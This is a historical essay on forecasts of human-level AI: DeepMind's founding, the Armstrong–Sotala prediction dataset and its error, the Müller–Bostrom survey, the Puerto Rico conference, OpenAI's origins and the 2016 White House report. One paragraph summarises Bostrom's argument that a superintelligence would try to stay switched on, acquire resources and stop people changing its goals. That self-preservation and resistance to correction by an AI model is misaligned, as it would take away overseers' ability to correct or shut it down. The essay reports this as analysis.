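Legg met Demis Hassabis, a games designer turned neuroscientist, at University College London, and they founded DeepMind in 2010 with Mustafa Suleyman. Hassabis has since said that they thought of it as a 20-year project, which implies a date of about 2030. He said this after the company had become famous, but it fits what Legg was publishing at the time. Founders who expected AGI in 2100 also probably would not have asked investors to fund a company to build it.

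Legg already thought the technology was dangerous. In his 2008 doctoral thesis, he argued that even a small chance of truly intelligent machines in the foreseeable future made it prudent to prepare, because by the time they seemed likely it would be too late to think the issues through. In the 2011 interview, he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", just ahead of an engineered pathogen. He said the chance of human extinction within a year of human-level AI might be 5% or 50%, and that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

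The early date therefore gave Legg a reason both to build the machine and to worry about it. His 2008 comment suggests how he connected the two. He thought that safety work needed a concrete design and that the people who finished first would matter most. On that view, joining the race is a way to make it safer, an argument Yudkowsky had rejected in 2002. However, Legg's comment does not mention DeepMind, and only the order of events connects it with the company he founded two years later.

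### The ethics board

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported $400 million or more. The technology news site The Information reported that Google had agreed to set up an ethics board as part of the deal. Hassabis later confirmed that the founders had negotiated conditions, including one that kept DeepMind's technology out of military and intelligence work.

Much less is known about what the board did. Suleyman said in 2015 that Google would name the members, but it never published a list. According to later press accounts, the board met that year at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, with Musk among those present, and apparently never met again. In January 2017 *The Guardian* was still asking what had become of the board. That October DeepMind opened a research unit called Ethics & Society and named the unit's outside advisers, but it was separate from the board and had no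 stated power over the company.

In 2019 *The Economist*'s sister magazine *1843* reported that the founders and Google had signed an "Ethics and Safety Review Agreement" before the sale. It reportedly gave the board ultimate control over any AGI that DeepMind built. If so, the founders had negotiated a rule for an event that many computer scientists at the time thought remote or impossible, which suggests that they took it seriously. Neither side has published the agreement, so outsiders cannot check whether it mentions a date or how it defines AGI. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that Google had ended years of talks about giving DeepMind a more independent legal structure, and that a council of mostly Google executives would oversee DeepMind's work.

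### Whether early dates drew people into building AI

The Singularity Institute warned about AI, but its introductions also helped AI developers find funding. The investor Peter Thiel had matched up to $100,000 of donations to the institute in the winter of 2005–2006. Hassabis and Legg met him through the institute's Singularity Summit in 2010, where both spoke, and his fund became one of DeepMind's first large backers. In February 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took the subject seriously, and had been "critical in the decision to start openai".

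Altman was in a position to know about OpenAI, though he may also have enjoyed crediting a fierce critic with what that critic most opposed. He did not mention dates in his message. Yudkowsky had stopped giving target years long before OpenAI opened in 2015, and by then he was spreading the idea that superintelligence was possible and would matter more than anything else. That idea can attract builders without a date, as Good's did. A near date makes the idea more urgent, most clearly in Yudkowsky's own plan of 2000, which never produced a machine.

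In 2011, Legg told an interviewer that AI researchers paid too little attention to the risks, but that greater awareness could do harm as well as good. By the time the mainstream began to worry, he said, large companies or governments might secretly panic and start an arms race.

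## The study that found predictions cluster 15 to 25 years ahead

At the end of 2009 Legg predicted human-level AI in about 18 years, which was a common estimate. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kaj Sotala of the Singularity Institute found that public predictions most often placed it 15 to 25 years ahead, and that many failed predictions from earlier decades had done the same. Their paper gave some statistical support to the old joke that AI is always 20 years away. It also contained a serious mistake, which became known in 2016.

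### Turning 95 predictions into dates

The Singularity Institute paid for the data, which Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter collected by searching the literature. They found 257 predictions about AI made between 1950 and 2012, of which 95 gave some idea of when human-level AI would arrive. Sotala sorted them into categories, and Armstrong reduced each one to a single year.

In *AI timeline prediction data*, Armstrong explained how he chose a date for each prediction. He took the midpoint if a forecaster gave a range, and the year given a 50% chance if a forecaster named one. If a source reported several experts, he used the middle expert's date. He did not adjust dates for superintelligence or partial AI, because there were few of either and about the same number of each. One of the 95 predictions was his own, a 2007 forecast of AI in 2207 that he no longer believed.

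Armstrong had to interpret some predictions to give them a date. If someone wrote in 2000 that AI would arrive "within 40 years", the prediction could be dated to 2020, the midpoint of the range, or to 2040, the deadline. Only 2020 falls in the 15-to-25-year band, so the size of the cluster depends partly on how Armstrong read such phrases.

### Why experts might do badly

Armstrong and Sotala expected poor results before they looked at the predicted dates. Psychologists had found that experts judge well when they repeat a task often, soon learn whether they were right, and can divide the problem into manageable parts. A weather forecaster who predicts rain learns the next day whether it fell. Nobody had built a human-level machine, so AI forecasters had no earlier cases to learn from and might wait decades to learn whether they were right. Of ten conditions that help or hurt expert judgement,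 Armstrong and Sotala thought only one clearly favoured AI forecasters: people expect them to make some errors.

Forecasters could have improved their chances of being right by breaking the problem down, building a model or testing themselves on nearer events. A surprising number did none of these. Armstrong and Sotala cited Good's 1962 guess and Armstrong's own 2007 forecast as examples of dates based only on the forecaster's feelings.

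The study also distinguished "grind" from "insight". A manager can often estimate how long a large project will take if it needs only money and hard work. It is much harder to predict when somebody will have a new idea, and the study's example was the Riemann hypothesis, a then-unsolved problem in mathematics. Hardware extrapolation treats AI as grind, and many forecasters who used it never showed that no new ideas were needed.

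This theoretical argument doesn't depend on the dataset, and it is a good reason to distrust precise dates, but it doesn't imply that the dates are too early. Someone who never gets feedback can just as easily be too pessimistic. In Todd's 2026 check, nearly all the groups had been too pessimistic about recent progress.

### The cluster

Armstrong and Sotala counted 62 predictions as expert and 33 as non-expert. Of these, 21 expert and 13 non-expert predictions put AI 16 to 25 years away, which is 36% of the total. If everyone had chosen a wait at random between zero and 50 years, the figure for that ten-year band would have been 20%, so there is a real peak, but nearly two thirds of the predictions fell outside it. The expert predictions also varied widely, and gaps of 50 years between them were common.

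One popular explanation for the peak is that researchers choose dates about 20 years away because that is near enough to make their work seem relevant, and far enough away that nobody can prove them wrong for most of their careers. The counts are consistent with this, but they don't measure motives.

The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed had much the same spread of waits until human-level AI as the others. Armstrong and Sotala took this as a sign that newer predictions might suffer from the same biases. The inference is weak because human-level AI had not arrived by 2012, so every prediction that had expired by then was bound to be wrong, however well it was reasoned. The comparison shows only that earlier and later forecasters predicted similar waits.

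Another popular theory, the "Maes-Garreau law", fit the predictions poorly. Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, proposed it in 2007. It holds that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these (22%) fell within five years of the expected death.

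### The spreadsheet error

Expert and non-expert predictions looked so alike that Armstrong and Sotala found no sign that experts added anything. That comparison was wrong. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) points out that the published data had no column showing who was an expert. One column recorded how each forecaster had arrived at a date, and "expert authority" was one of its eight options. It apparently covered both experts who gave an opinion without further argument and non-experts who relied on what experts had told them. This label was on 62 predictions, the same number that Armstrong and Sotala had treated as expert predictions.

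The labels could therefore place an AI researcher who offered an argument among the non-experts and a journalist who quoted researchers among the experts. Brad Darrach, who wrote the *Life* article with the disputed Minsky quotation, was in the expert group, and the AI theorist Marcus Hutter was in the non-expert group. Good, Moravec and Kurzweil were in both. About ten of the 95 labels were obviously doubtful as a guide to expertise, and Grace thought another 30 or so were doubtful for other reasons.

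Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the mistake. Sotala (2016), in a post also called *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, blamed a misunderstanding about what the data meant, and pointed out that Grace could find the error only because he and Armstrong had published the data. By then, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) had repeated the claim in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, and Müller and Bostrom had cited the 2012 paper in their survey.

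Sotala still thought that AI experts were poor at predicting dates, because they disagreed with one another, many had already been wrong, and psychological research gave no reason to expect better. The disagreement is weaker evidence of this than it looks, because the forecasters were not all predicting the same thing. Grace (2015) had found in *Update on all the AI predictions* that some meant an almost perfect replica of a person, and others meant software that could do a worker's job for less money.

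### The re-analysis

*MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, by Grace's research group AI Impacts, reports what a cleaned version of the data shows. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the later name of the Singularity Institute.) AI Impacts removed duplicates, repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, and some entries that seemed to come from a biased search. It also removed survey results, each of which the original dataset had treated as one person's opinion, including Michie's survey of 67 computer scientists. After a few additions, the dataset contained 65 predictions.

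The first generation seems to have been unusually optimistic in public. All six predictions from before 1980 gave a shorter wait than the overall median of 30 years. If those forecasters had been no more optimistic than later ones, each prediction would have had an even chance of falling below the median, and the chance of all six doing so would have been 1 in 64. Predictions from before and after 2000 did not differ in this way. The early optimism may have been limited to people in the field who published predictions, since most of Michie's respondents expected to wait more than 20 years.

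Among the forecasters, AI Impacts also separated researchers working toward general intelligence from other AI researchers. Armstrong then calculated how far ahead each group's predictions were.

| Group | Median date, predictions since 2000 | Share predicting a wait of 10–25 years | Share predicting more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
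| Futurists | 2030 | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 2101 | 13% | 50% |
| All | 2042 | 36% | 22% |

AGI researchers gave a median date 18 years earlier than other AI researchers, probably in part because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose it as a career. The table also suggests that experts and outsiders gave quite different dates after all, but the median for "others" comes from only six people. Armstrong thought every group except the last still favoured waits of 10 to 25 years. But the cluster looks weaker than before, because the 36% is now spread over 15 years instead of ten. The comparison is rough, since the two counts are based on different interpretations of the forecasters' statements.

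People who published predictions also gave dates roughly a decade earlier than similar people who answered surveys. For instance, the median answer in a survey at a 2009 AGI conference was 2040, compared with 2033 for AGI researchers who had made public statements. About half the surveys showed such a gap, and the rest showed little or none. People who expect AI early have more reason to publish their dates, as in the first generation, while surveys also reach people who would never have announced one. The true gap may be larger than a decade, because a person who announces that AI will exist by 2060 may think it likely by 2040.

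The cleaned data also allowed a second test of the Maes-Garreau law. If people expected AI to arrive near the end of their own lives, 30-year-olds would predict a wait of about 50 years and 70-year-olds about 15, giving a strong negative correlation between age and predicted wait. The correlation was −0.017, so age accounted for about 0.03% of the variation in the forecasts.

### A small circle of forecasters

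The sample was still unrepresentative after the data were cleaned. Muehlhauser, who had commissioned the original collection for the Singularity Institute, later found that about 70% of the 65 forecasts came from three groups. Five were by the earliest AI scientists. Eighteen came from a close-knit set of futurists who had talked to one another since the 1990s, many of them on the same mailing lists. Twenty-three came from interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012 and mostly published on LessWrong, a website the Singularity Institute had created. Muehlhauser suspected that people better acquainted with machine learning researchers would have collected a fairly different set of forecasts.

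People who share sources tend to share mistakes, so counting their forecasts separately exaggerates the evidence. Suppose 18 people estimate when human-level AI will arrive, each from separate evidence, and each is typically wrong by 20 years in either direction. Many of the errors cancel out, so their average is typically wrong by only about five years. Now suppose all 18 start from the same book, whose date is typically wrong by 16 years, and each makes a personal adjustment that is typically wrong by 12. Each forecaster is as unreliable as before, since 16² + 12² = 20². But averaging reduces only the personal errors, so the average is still typically wrong by about 16 years, and the 18 forecasts together provide about as much evidence as one and a half independent ones.

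Legg, one of the people Kruel interviewed, took his basic argument from a book by Kurzweil, and Hibbard cited both Kurzweil and Moravec. Connections like these also make the cluster harder to interpret. If a few dozen acquaintances favoured dates about 20 years away, the cluster may reflect the views of their circle rather than how people in general predict AI.

### Is AI always 20 years away?

The saying is partly right. Many of the people who published a date before 2012 chose one about 20 years away, and the earliest of them were wrong. But most chose a nearer or later date, and the saying also implies that the wait never gets shorter. Legg's wait did get shorter, because his central date has stayed close to 2028. It was 18 years away in 2009 and about two years away by late 2026.

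The joke now uses a shorter period. Axios' *AI's promised nirvana is always a few years off* (2025) criticizes the industry for repeatedly promising imminent breakthroughs that never arrive. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Predicts AGI by 2026* (2025) reports that Musk predicted in 2024 that AGI would arrive in 2025. There is good reason to ignore a forecaster whose date slips by a year every year, but these waits are much shorter than 20 years. Expected dates also move earlier. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes growing doubt about early dates in 2025, then a sudden change in early 2026, when many experts began predicting an imminent intelligence explosion.

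Armstrong and Sotala wanted forecasters to be much less certain, but they did not conclude that AI was further away than people thought. Greater uncertainty can strengthen the case for early preparation. For example, someone in 2012 might have expected human-level AI in 2032, with a bell-shaped curve of probability around that year and only a 2% chance of arrival by 2022. Making the curve four times as wide and dropping the part before 2012 raises that chance to about 18%.

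### Failed forecasts as a reason to wait

Several writers have nevertheless used the record of missed dates to argue against new policies or to play down the danger. Atkinson (2017) began *Artificial Intelligence, Robotics, and the Future of Work* with alarming predictions, including the forecast, which Minsky denied making, of a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. He then revealed that several of the predictions dated from the 1970s and 1980s, and later rejected a tax on robots and a universal basic income. Atkinson, who wrote for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, made a better argument from productivity figures. If robots were rapidly replacing people, output per worker should have been growing faster than usual, but since 2008 American productivity had grown at only half its earlier rate. This was good evidence that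 robots were not rapidly replacing people in 2017, but not that they wouldn't be by 2030.

In the same year Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, argued in Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* that AI had developed "much slower than predicted", which left plenty of time to build in safeguards against losing control of it. But he did not estimate how long the safeguards would take, so nobody can tell from his argument whether there is enough time. He also cited the "zero percent historical success rate of apocalyptic predictions". For predictions of human extinction, that rate would be zero even if one had been correct, because nobody would have survived to record it.

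James Lewis's CSIS essay, *Waiting for Skynet*, grew out of one he had written for the US National Intelligence Council. Lewis noted that even people who thought AI would differ from earlier automation admitted that their fears "won't be realized for decades", and he concluded that education and research investment were the immediate problems. His argument relies on a forecast of a distant date, so it is hard to reconcile with Shermer's, which relies on the failure of past forecasts. If the record shows that people can't predict when human-level AI will arrive, it undermines a forecast of "decades" as much as a forecast of ten years.

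These essays show that anyone who wanted a reason to wait could point to the record of failed predictions, though none shows that a government dropped a measure because of it. Grace had examined the same record more closely in 2015 and came away more worried. She didn't trust the dates much, since most seemed to be gut reactions, but she thought they carried some information. Surveys at the time put a 10% chance of human-level AI in the 2020s, which seemed to her too soon for people to be ready.

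## The Müller and Bostrom survey and the campaign of 2014–2015

People quoted *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) far more than any other survey available when Grace wrote in 2015. It reported that experts gave human-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by about 2040. The figure had reached a wide audience before the paper was published, through Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Within eighteen months of the book's publication, AI researchers had met in Puerto Rico to discuss the risks, thousands of people had signed an open letter, Elon Musk had given $10 million for safety research, and he and several others had founded OpenAI. The timing suggests that the forecast had a large influence, but few of the people involved cited a predicted date as their reason for acting.

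### Four groups and one definition

Müller and Bostrom sent an online questionnaire to four groups between November 2012 and May 2013. The first had attended a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI, where few people did technical work and many doubted that progress would be easy. The second had attended two AGI conferences in Oxford in December 2012 and mostly wanted the field to return to building general intelligence. The third were members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which admits only published researchers. The fourth were the 100 most cited living authors in AI, according to a Microsoft search engine for academic papers.

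Müller and Bostrom defined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) as a machine able to carry out most human professions "at least as well as a typical human." They used "high-level" because they thought the notion of a "human level" was elusive and put some people off. Respondents had to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption." They named the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, or ticked "never."

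The survey's condition raises the probabilities. Suppose a respondent gave HLMI a 90% chance by 2075 under the condition, but also saw a 10% chance of a nuclear war or similar disaster before then that would prevent it. Without the condition, the respondent would give HLMI only an 81% chance by 2075.

| Group | Replies | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance | Chance of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI | Chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome |
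|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thessaloniki conference | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 60% | 35% |
| Oxford AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 90% | 36% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 55% | 19% |
| Most cited authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 50% | 21% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 75% | 31% |

The survey's dates for HLMI are medians. It also asked about superintelligence, meaning machines that greatly surpass every human in most professions. The combined group gave this a median chance of 10% within two years of HLMI and 75% within 30 years. On the long-run effect of HLMI on humanity, respondents gave a mean chance of 52% to good or extremely good outcomes and 31% to bad or extremely bad ones, including 18% to an "existential catastrophe". In their summary, Müller and Bostrom appear to apply the 31% to superintelligence,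 although the question mentioned only HLMI.

### Who answered and what they meant

Fewer than a third of the people invited replied, and those who thought the idea of HLMI was confused had the least reason to reply. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at the Thessaloniki conference, refused to answer "such a biased questionnaire" and called it a waste of time. The invitation to the most cited authors also said that Bostrom would use the results in a book with "Dangers" in its subtitle, which may have attracted some of them and annoyed others.

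Müller and Bostrom tested for this bias by pressing 28 people who had not replied, 11 from Thessaloniki and 17 from the most cited authors. Three answered. The two highly cited authors expected HLMI earlier than their group's median, and the person from Thessaloniki expected it later. Müller and Bostrom found no sign that the majority who had not replied expected later dates, but admitted that the sample was too small to be confident. The test also could not have reached anyone as determined not to answer as Dreyfus. Among the most cited authors, about 15 of the 29 who replied gave HLMI an even chance by 2050. The share among all 100 could therefore be anywhere from 15% to 86%, depending on what the other 71 thought.

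A second objection is that two thirds of the replies came from people who had attended Müller and Bostrom's own events. Müller had organised the conference in Thessaloniki, and he and Bostrom had organised or hosted those in Oxford. Attendees of the AGI conferences alone supplied 42% of the replies. Müller and Bostrom acknowledged that this group was probably biased towards early dates, but still included it in the combined figures, which brought the median date for an even chance down to the famous 2040. The other three groups gave medians of 2048, 2050 and 2050, so their combined median must fall between 2048 and 2050.

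Müller and Bostrom left answers of "never" out of their averages, apparently including the medians, which also made the forecasts earlier. Seven respondents said that the chance of HLMI would never reach 50%, and 28 said that it would never reach 90%. Counting "never" as later than any date would hardly move the 50% date, but it would push the 90% date past 2075.

Müller and Bostrom conceded that their definition should have specified what "most" meant, and whether it referred to professions or the people who work in them. The answers to another question suggest that some respondents had not thought much about the definition. About 30 said that no research method would ever contribute to HLMI, yet at most seven of these can have ticked "never" when asked by what year HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing. Unless the others skipped that question, they gave a year, which is hard to reconcile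 with their answer about research methods.

Other questions produced much later dates. In 2006, at a conference marking 50 years since the Dartmouth workshop that gave AI its name, 123 participants estimated the earliest date at which machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence. About four fifths answered more than 50 years or never. Simulating every aspect of human intelligence is harder than doing most jobs, which may explain some of the gap. The economist Robin Hanson asked researchers how far their own branch of AI had come towards human level in the last 20 years. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book, most said 10% or less. At a steady pace, 10% in 20 years leaves 180 years to go. Progress may not be steady, but researchers who give that answer and also expect their field to reach human level in 30 years are implicitly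 predicting a great acceleration.

Müller and Bostrom's general reply was that they had wanted to find out what experts believed and had not tried to produce well-founded predictions.

### The most cited authors on their own

Muehlhauser judged in 2016 that only the sample of most-cited authors avoided three faults common to surveys of this kind. In the others, most respondents were not AI scientists, were HLMI enthusiasts, or had not been selected by an objective rule. He still concluded that people knew very little about when HLMI would arrive, and gave his own 70% range as 10 to 120 years.

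Using this group alone moves the date for a 50% chance from 2040 to 2050, but moves the date for a 10% chance only from 2022 to 2024. A government worried about being caught unprepared would therefore have had nearly the same reason to start work in 2014 with either set of figures.

The answers about what would follow HLMI differ more. The combined group gave HLMI an even chance by 2040 and superintelligence a 75% chance within 30 years of it. Multiplying these gives at least a 37% chance of superintelligence by 2070, and the same calculation for the most cited authors gives at least 25% by 2080. The calculation is rough because it treats group medians as one person's opinions. The most cited authors also gave existential catastrophe an average chance of 8%, compared with 24% from the AGI conferences. So they gave more support to the claim that HLMI might come soon than to the claim that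 it would be catastrophic. But if the 8% figure were reliable, that chance of human extinction or something comparable would justify a great deal of preparation.

### How much *Superintelligence* depends on a date

Bostrom presents the survey in a few pages at the end of his first chapter. He includes the condition about disruption and warns that the samples were small and perhaps unrepresentative. He keeps the definition of the target but renames the target "human-level machine intelligence", a term he and Müller had avoided in the questionnaire. For comparison, he quotes the AI historian Nils Nilsson, who gave 2030, 2050 and 2100 for the three probabilities.

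Bostrom thought the respondents were too confident that HLMI would arrive this century. They gave only a 10% chance that it would not exist by 2075, and he thought 10% was too low even for 2100. He drew only what he called a weak conclusion from the survey: HLMI had a fairly sizeable chance of arriving by mid-century and some chance of arriving much sooner or much later, so the subject deserved a closer look.

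The rest of the book is mostly about what a superintelligence would do. Bostrom argues that a machine can combine great intelligence with almost any goal. Whatever the goal, the machine would probably find it useful to stay switched on, acquire resources and stop people from changing that goal. If its designers had specified the goal badly, those tendencies could be fatal, and a rapid gain in ability might leave no time for corrections. The strength of this argument does not depend on when HLMI arrives, and Bostrom states that he does not assume a breakthrough is near.

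The decision to start work now does require some idea of timing. If everyone knew that HLMI was 300 years away, a reader could accept all the claims about its danger and still leave the problem to later people who would understand the machines better. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of Bostrom's book, Brundage (2015) supplied the missing comparison between the time available and the difficulty of the work. He wrote that highly intelligent machines might be decades away or more, but that keeping them safe was hard enough to justify serious research already. This argument works with a very rough forecast because it depends only on the possibility that preparation may take as long as the wait for HLMI. However, Bostrom could not say how long preparation would take.

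Müller and Bostrom offered two versions of the argument. In the first, experts expect superintelligence in a few decades and think it may well be bad, which is reason enough for research. The second, which they called more modest, is that nobody has a compelling reason to think that progress will stop, or that superintelligent machines will be good for people, so people should investigate. Because the second version has no date, it can hold even if a forecast fails, but it gives a funder no reason to prefer this problem to others that are certainly urgent.

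Newspapers were less careful with the figures. The NZ Herald presented them as the research community's best predictions, and official reports later quoted them.

### Etzioni's objection

Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, made the best-known attack on the survey. He complained that Bostrom's main evidence about dates was a poll of opinions, and ran his own poll in March 2016. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 of 193 AAAI fellows said when they expected superintelligence. None chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. Etzioni called anything beyond 25 years too distant to foresee and concluded that few experts considered AI a threat to humanity.

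In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, pointed out that Oren Etzioni's survey had not asked about threats. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" and was very worried. They added that by Etzioni's logic people should also ignore climate change, and noted that more than half of the highly cited authors who had replied to Bostrom's survey saw at least a 15% chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome.

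Dafoe and Russell were right that the two surveys agree about dates. If HLMI has an even chance of arriving by 2050 and superintelligence usually takes some years longer, most people asked in 2016 should choose "more than 25 years" for superintelligence. Their claim that the results were entirely consistent was less convincing, because a quarter of Etzioni's respondents answered "never", while only 4% of Müller and Bostrom's said that HLMI would never reach a 50% chance. The questions differ, but such a large gap suggests that sceptics were less likely to answer Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire. Müller and Bostrom had looked for this bias and not found it. Etzioni's argument that distant dates mean safety fails anyway, because it assumes that preparation takes less than 25 years.

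### The conference in Puerto Rico

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, led the Future of Life Institute, a charity founded in 2014 to reduce large risks from technology. In January 2015 it brought AI researchers, economists, lawyers and people worried about superintelligence to San Juan for three days. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists all three founders of DeepMind on the organising committee, along with Horvitz and Selman, who had chaired the AAAI panel in 2009. Vinge, Hibbard, Yudkowsky and Bostrom attended the conference, whereas the 2009 panel had included none of the well-known forecasters of human-level AI.

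The organisers gave a whole morning to how and when people would create human-level AI. Bostrom's slides for *The Road Ahead* began with the survey's table, then covered how quickly a machine might pass from human level to superintelligence and what the field needed. He wanted progress on controlling such machines, safety experts whom companies could hire, and more research institutions within two years. In the slides, he did not derive any deadline from the survey's dates.

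In his slides for *Creating Human-level AI*, Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, gave human-level AI a 25% chance of arriving by 2030, a 50% chance by 2040, and a 10% chance of never arriving. His median was the same as that of the survey Bostrom had presented. Sutton told researchers to consider the possibility when planning their careers. He compared trying to keep the machines under control to slavery and expected it to fail. He wanted people to prepare to share power instead.

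Sutton also projected from recent progress that a computer would become world champion at the board game Go in 2025, and Bostrom's book had suggested it would take about a decade. This was the one forecast that could soon be checked, and both men were much too cautious. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, in March 2016, and the top-ranked player a year later.

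Russell made the most careful argument about timing. His slides for *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence* listed as a misconception the idea that superintelligence is "right around the corner". He said few researchers believed it, but breakthroughs are hard to predict, and a non-negligible chance in the medium term was enough reason to start. He noted that the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" in September 1933, a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. He also imagined an alien civilisation that emails humanity to say it will arrive in 30 to 50 years and gets an out-of-office reply.

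The comparison with aliens is a little unfair because the aliens' arrival is already announced. But Russell also argued that preparation might be slow, because researchers need time to agree on standards and governments need even longer to agree on worldwide rules, while commercial and military interests grow stronger every year. His case therefore needed a significant chance of superintelligence within a few decades, which the survey supported, but it would have been much the same with a median of 2060.

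### The open letter and Musk's gift

Shortly after the conference, the organisers published an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Future of Life Institute, 2015), calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". To justify this research, the letter cites a broad consensus that AI research is "progressing steadily" and will increasingly affect society. It describes the research as timely and possible to begin immediately, but gives no date for human-level AI. The letter eventually gathered more than 11,000 signatures.

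Leaving out the date probably helped attract signatures, because a researcher who expected HLMI in 20 years could sign alongside one who thought it impossible but wanted safer driverless cars. The signatures are therefore good evidence that many AI researchers supported the research, but almost no evidence of when they expected HLMI.

Musk had spoken at the conference, and on 15 January he promised the institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015) quotes him as explaining that leading AI researchers were saying safety was important and that he agreed with them. His explanation suggests that the letter persuaded him to donate, or at least gave him a good occasion to do so.

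Bostrom's book had also impressed Musk, who recommended it on Twitter in August 2014 and added that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In November 2014 he wrote on the website Edge, in a comment that soon disappeared, that something seriously dangerous might happen within five years, or ten at most. He said that people without direct exposure to groups like DeepMind had no idea how fast the field was moving. This forecast gave him reason to act quickly, but he did not mention it when he announced the gift. He had not taken it from Müller and Bostrom, whose respondents gave HLMI only about a 10% chance within ten years.

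The institute divided the money among 37 projects that summer, with extra funding from Open Philanthropy. The Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* lists $136,000 for a study of keeping AI weapons under human control and $1.5 million for a research centre run by Oxford and Cambridge, which Bostrom was to lead. The weapons study was worthwhile whenever human-level AI might arrive, because such weapons already seemed feasible. The case for the centre rested more clearly on the prospect of superintelligence, though the grant was modest.

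### Why the founders started OpenAI

OpenAI opened in December 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory, with Musk and the investor Sam Altman as co-chairs and $1 billion in pledges. Its research director, Ilya Sutskever, had also been in Puerto Rico. The founders wrote in their announcement that "it's hard to predict when human-level AI might come within reach." When it did, they wanted a leading laboratory that would put everyone's good ahead of its own interests. Such a laboratory would take time to set up, so the uncertainty about timing was a reason to begin.

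Altman had made a similar argument on his blog that February. He praised Bostrom's book and criticised people who agreed that superhuman machines would be dangerous but were sure they were very far off. Greg Brockman, another founder, later recalled a dinner in the summer of 2015 at which the guests discussed how far away human-level AI seemed. But he wrote that most of the conversation was about what kind of organisation could make it beneficial.

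Altman gave a more specific reason in private. In a May 2015 email to Musk, later made public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he wrote that people almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. Google had bought DeepMind in 2014. Altman's reasoning depended on only a rough forecast of when Google might succeed. A new laboratory would have come too late to matter if Google had been a year from success, and Altman could have waited if it had been a century away.

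## How governments used the forecasts in 2016 and 2017

In 2016 and 2017, officials and researchers disagreed more about what governments should do about human-level AI than about when it might arrive. In May 2016, a member of the European Parliament warned in a draft resolution that AI might surpass people within a few decades and could threaten humanity's survival. That October, the White House concluded that human-level AI was decades away and should barely affect current policy. In January 2017, researchers funded by Finland's foreign ministry urged diplomats to take superintelligence seriously. The best-known evidence at the time was the Müller and Bostrom survey, which gave a median date of 2040.

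### The White House report

The American government set out its view in the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The Council, which coordinates federal science policy, had created a subcommittee on AI in May. Officials then held five public workshops and collected 161 written responses. Most of the report concerns technology that was already in use or close to it, such as drones, driverless cars and software that helps judges decide on bail.

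President Obama's science adviser, John Holdren, and the US chief technology officer, Megan Smith, wrote in the cover letter that machines were "very unlikely" to match people's broad intelligence within 20 years. In the main text, the Council agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI "will not be achieved for at least decades." It defined general AI as a system that appears at least as intelligent as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. This is a harder target than Müller and Bostrom's, which covered most professions rather than all cognitive tasks.

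The Council concluded in 2016 that human-level AI was far off. Its technical reason was that a "broad chasm" separated general AI from the narrow systems of the day. Each narrow application seemed to need its own methods, and decades of attempts to broaden them had made little headway. The Council also cited the field's history of excessive optimism, including Simon's chess prediction, so the failed forecasts of the 1950s contributed to the government's conclusion.

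The Council's own sources did not support so much confidence. It put the range of expert opinion at "2030 to centuries from now" in the footnote that mentions Simon, and 2030 was only 14 years away. Later in the report, it cited the Müller and Bostrom survey for an even chance of human-level AI by 2040, but did not mention the 10% chance by 2022. If the probability rises steadily between those dates, the survey implies a chance of about 41% by 2036, when Holdren and Smith's 20 years run out. The answers of the most cited authors alone imply about 28%, which is still too high to call "very unlikely". The Council's stricter definition may explain part of the gap, and the Council had good reasons to distrust the survey. But it said only that the predictions were highly uncertain, and uncertainty alone is not a reason to expect a later date.

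The Council also cited a review in which technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips, a finding that casts doubt on the Council's own 20-year forecast. It also reported that most of the 95 predictions in Armstrong's dataset put general AI within the next 20 years, which overstates the size of the cluster that Armstrong and Sotala had found.

### The same policies either way

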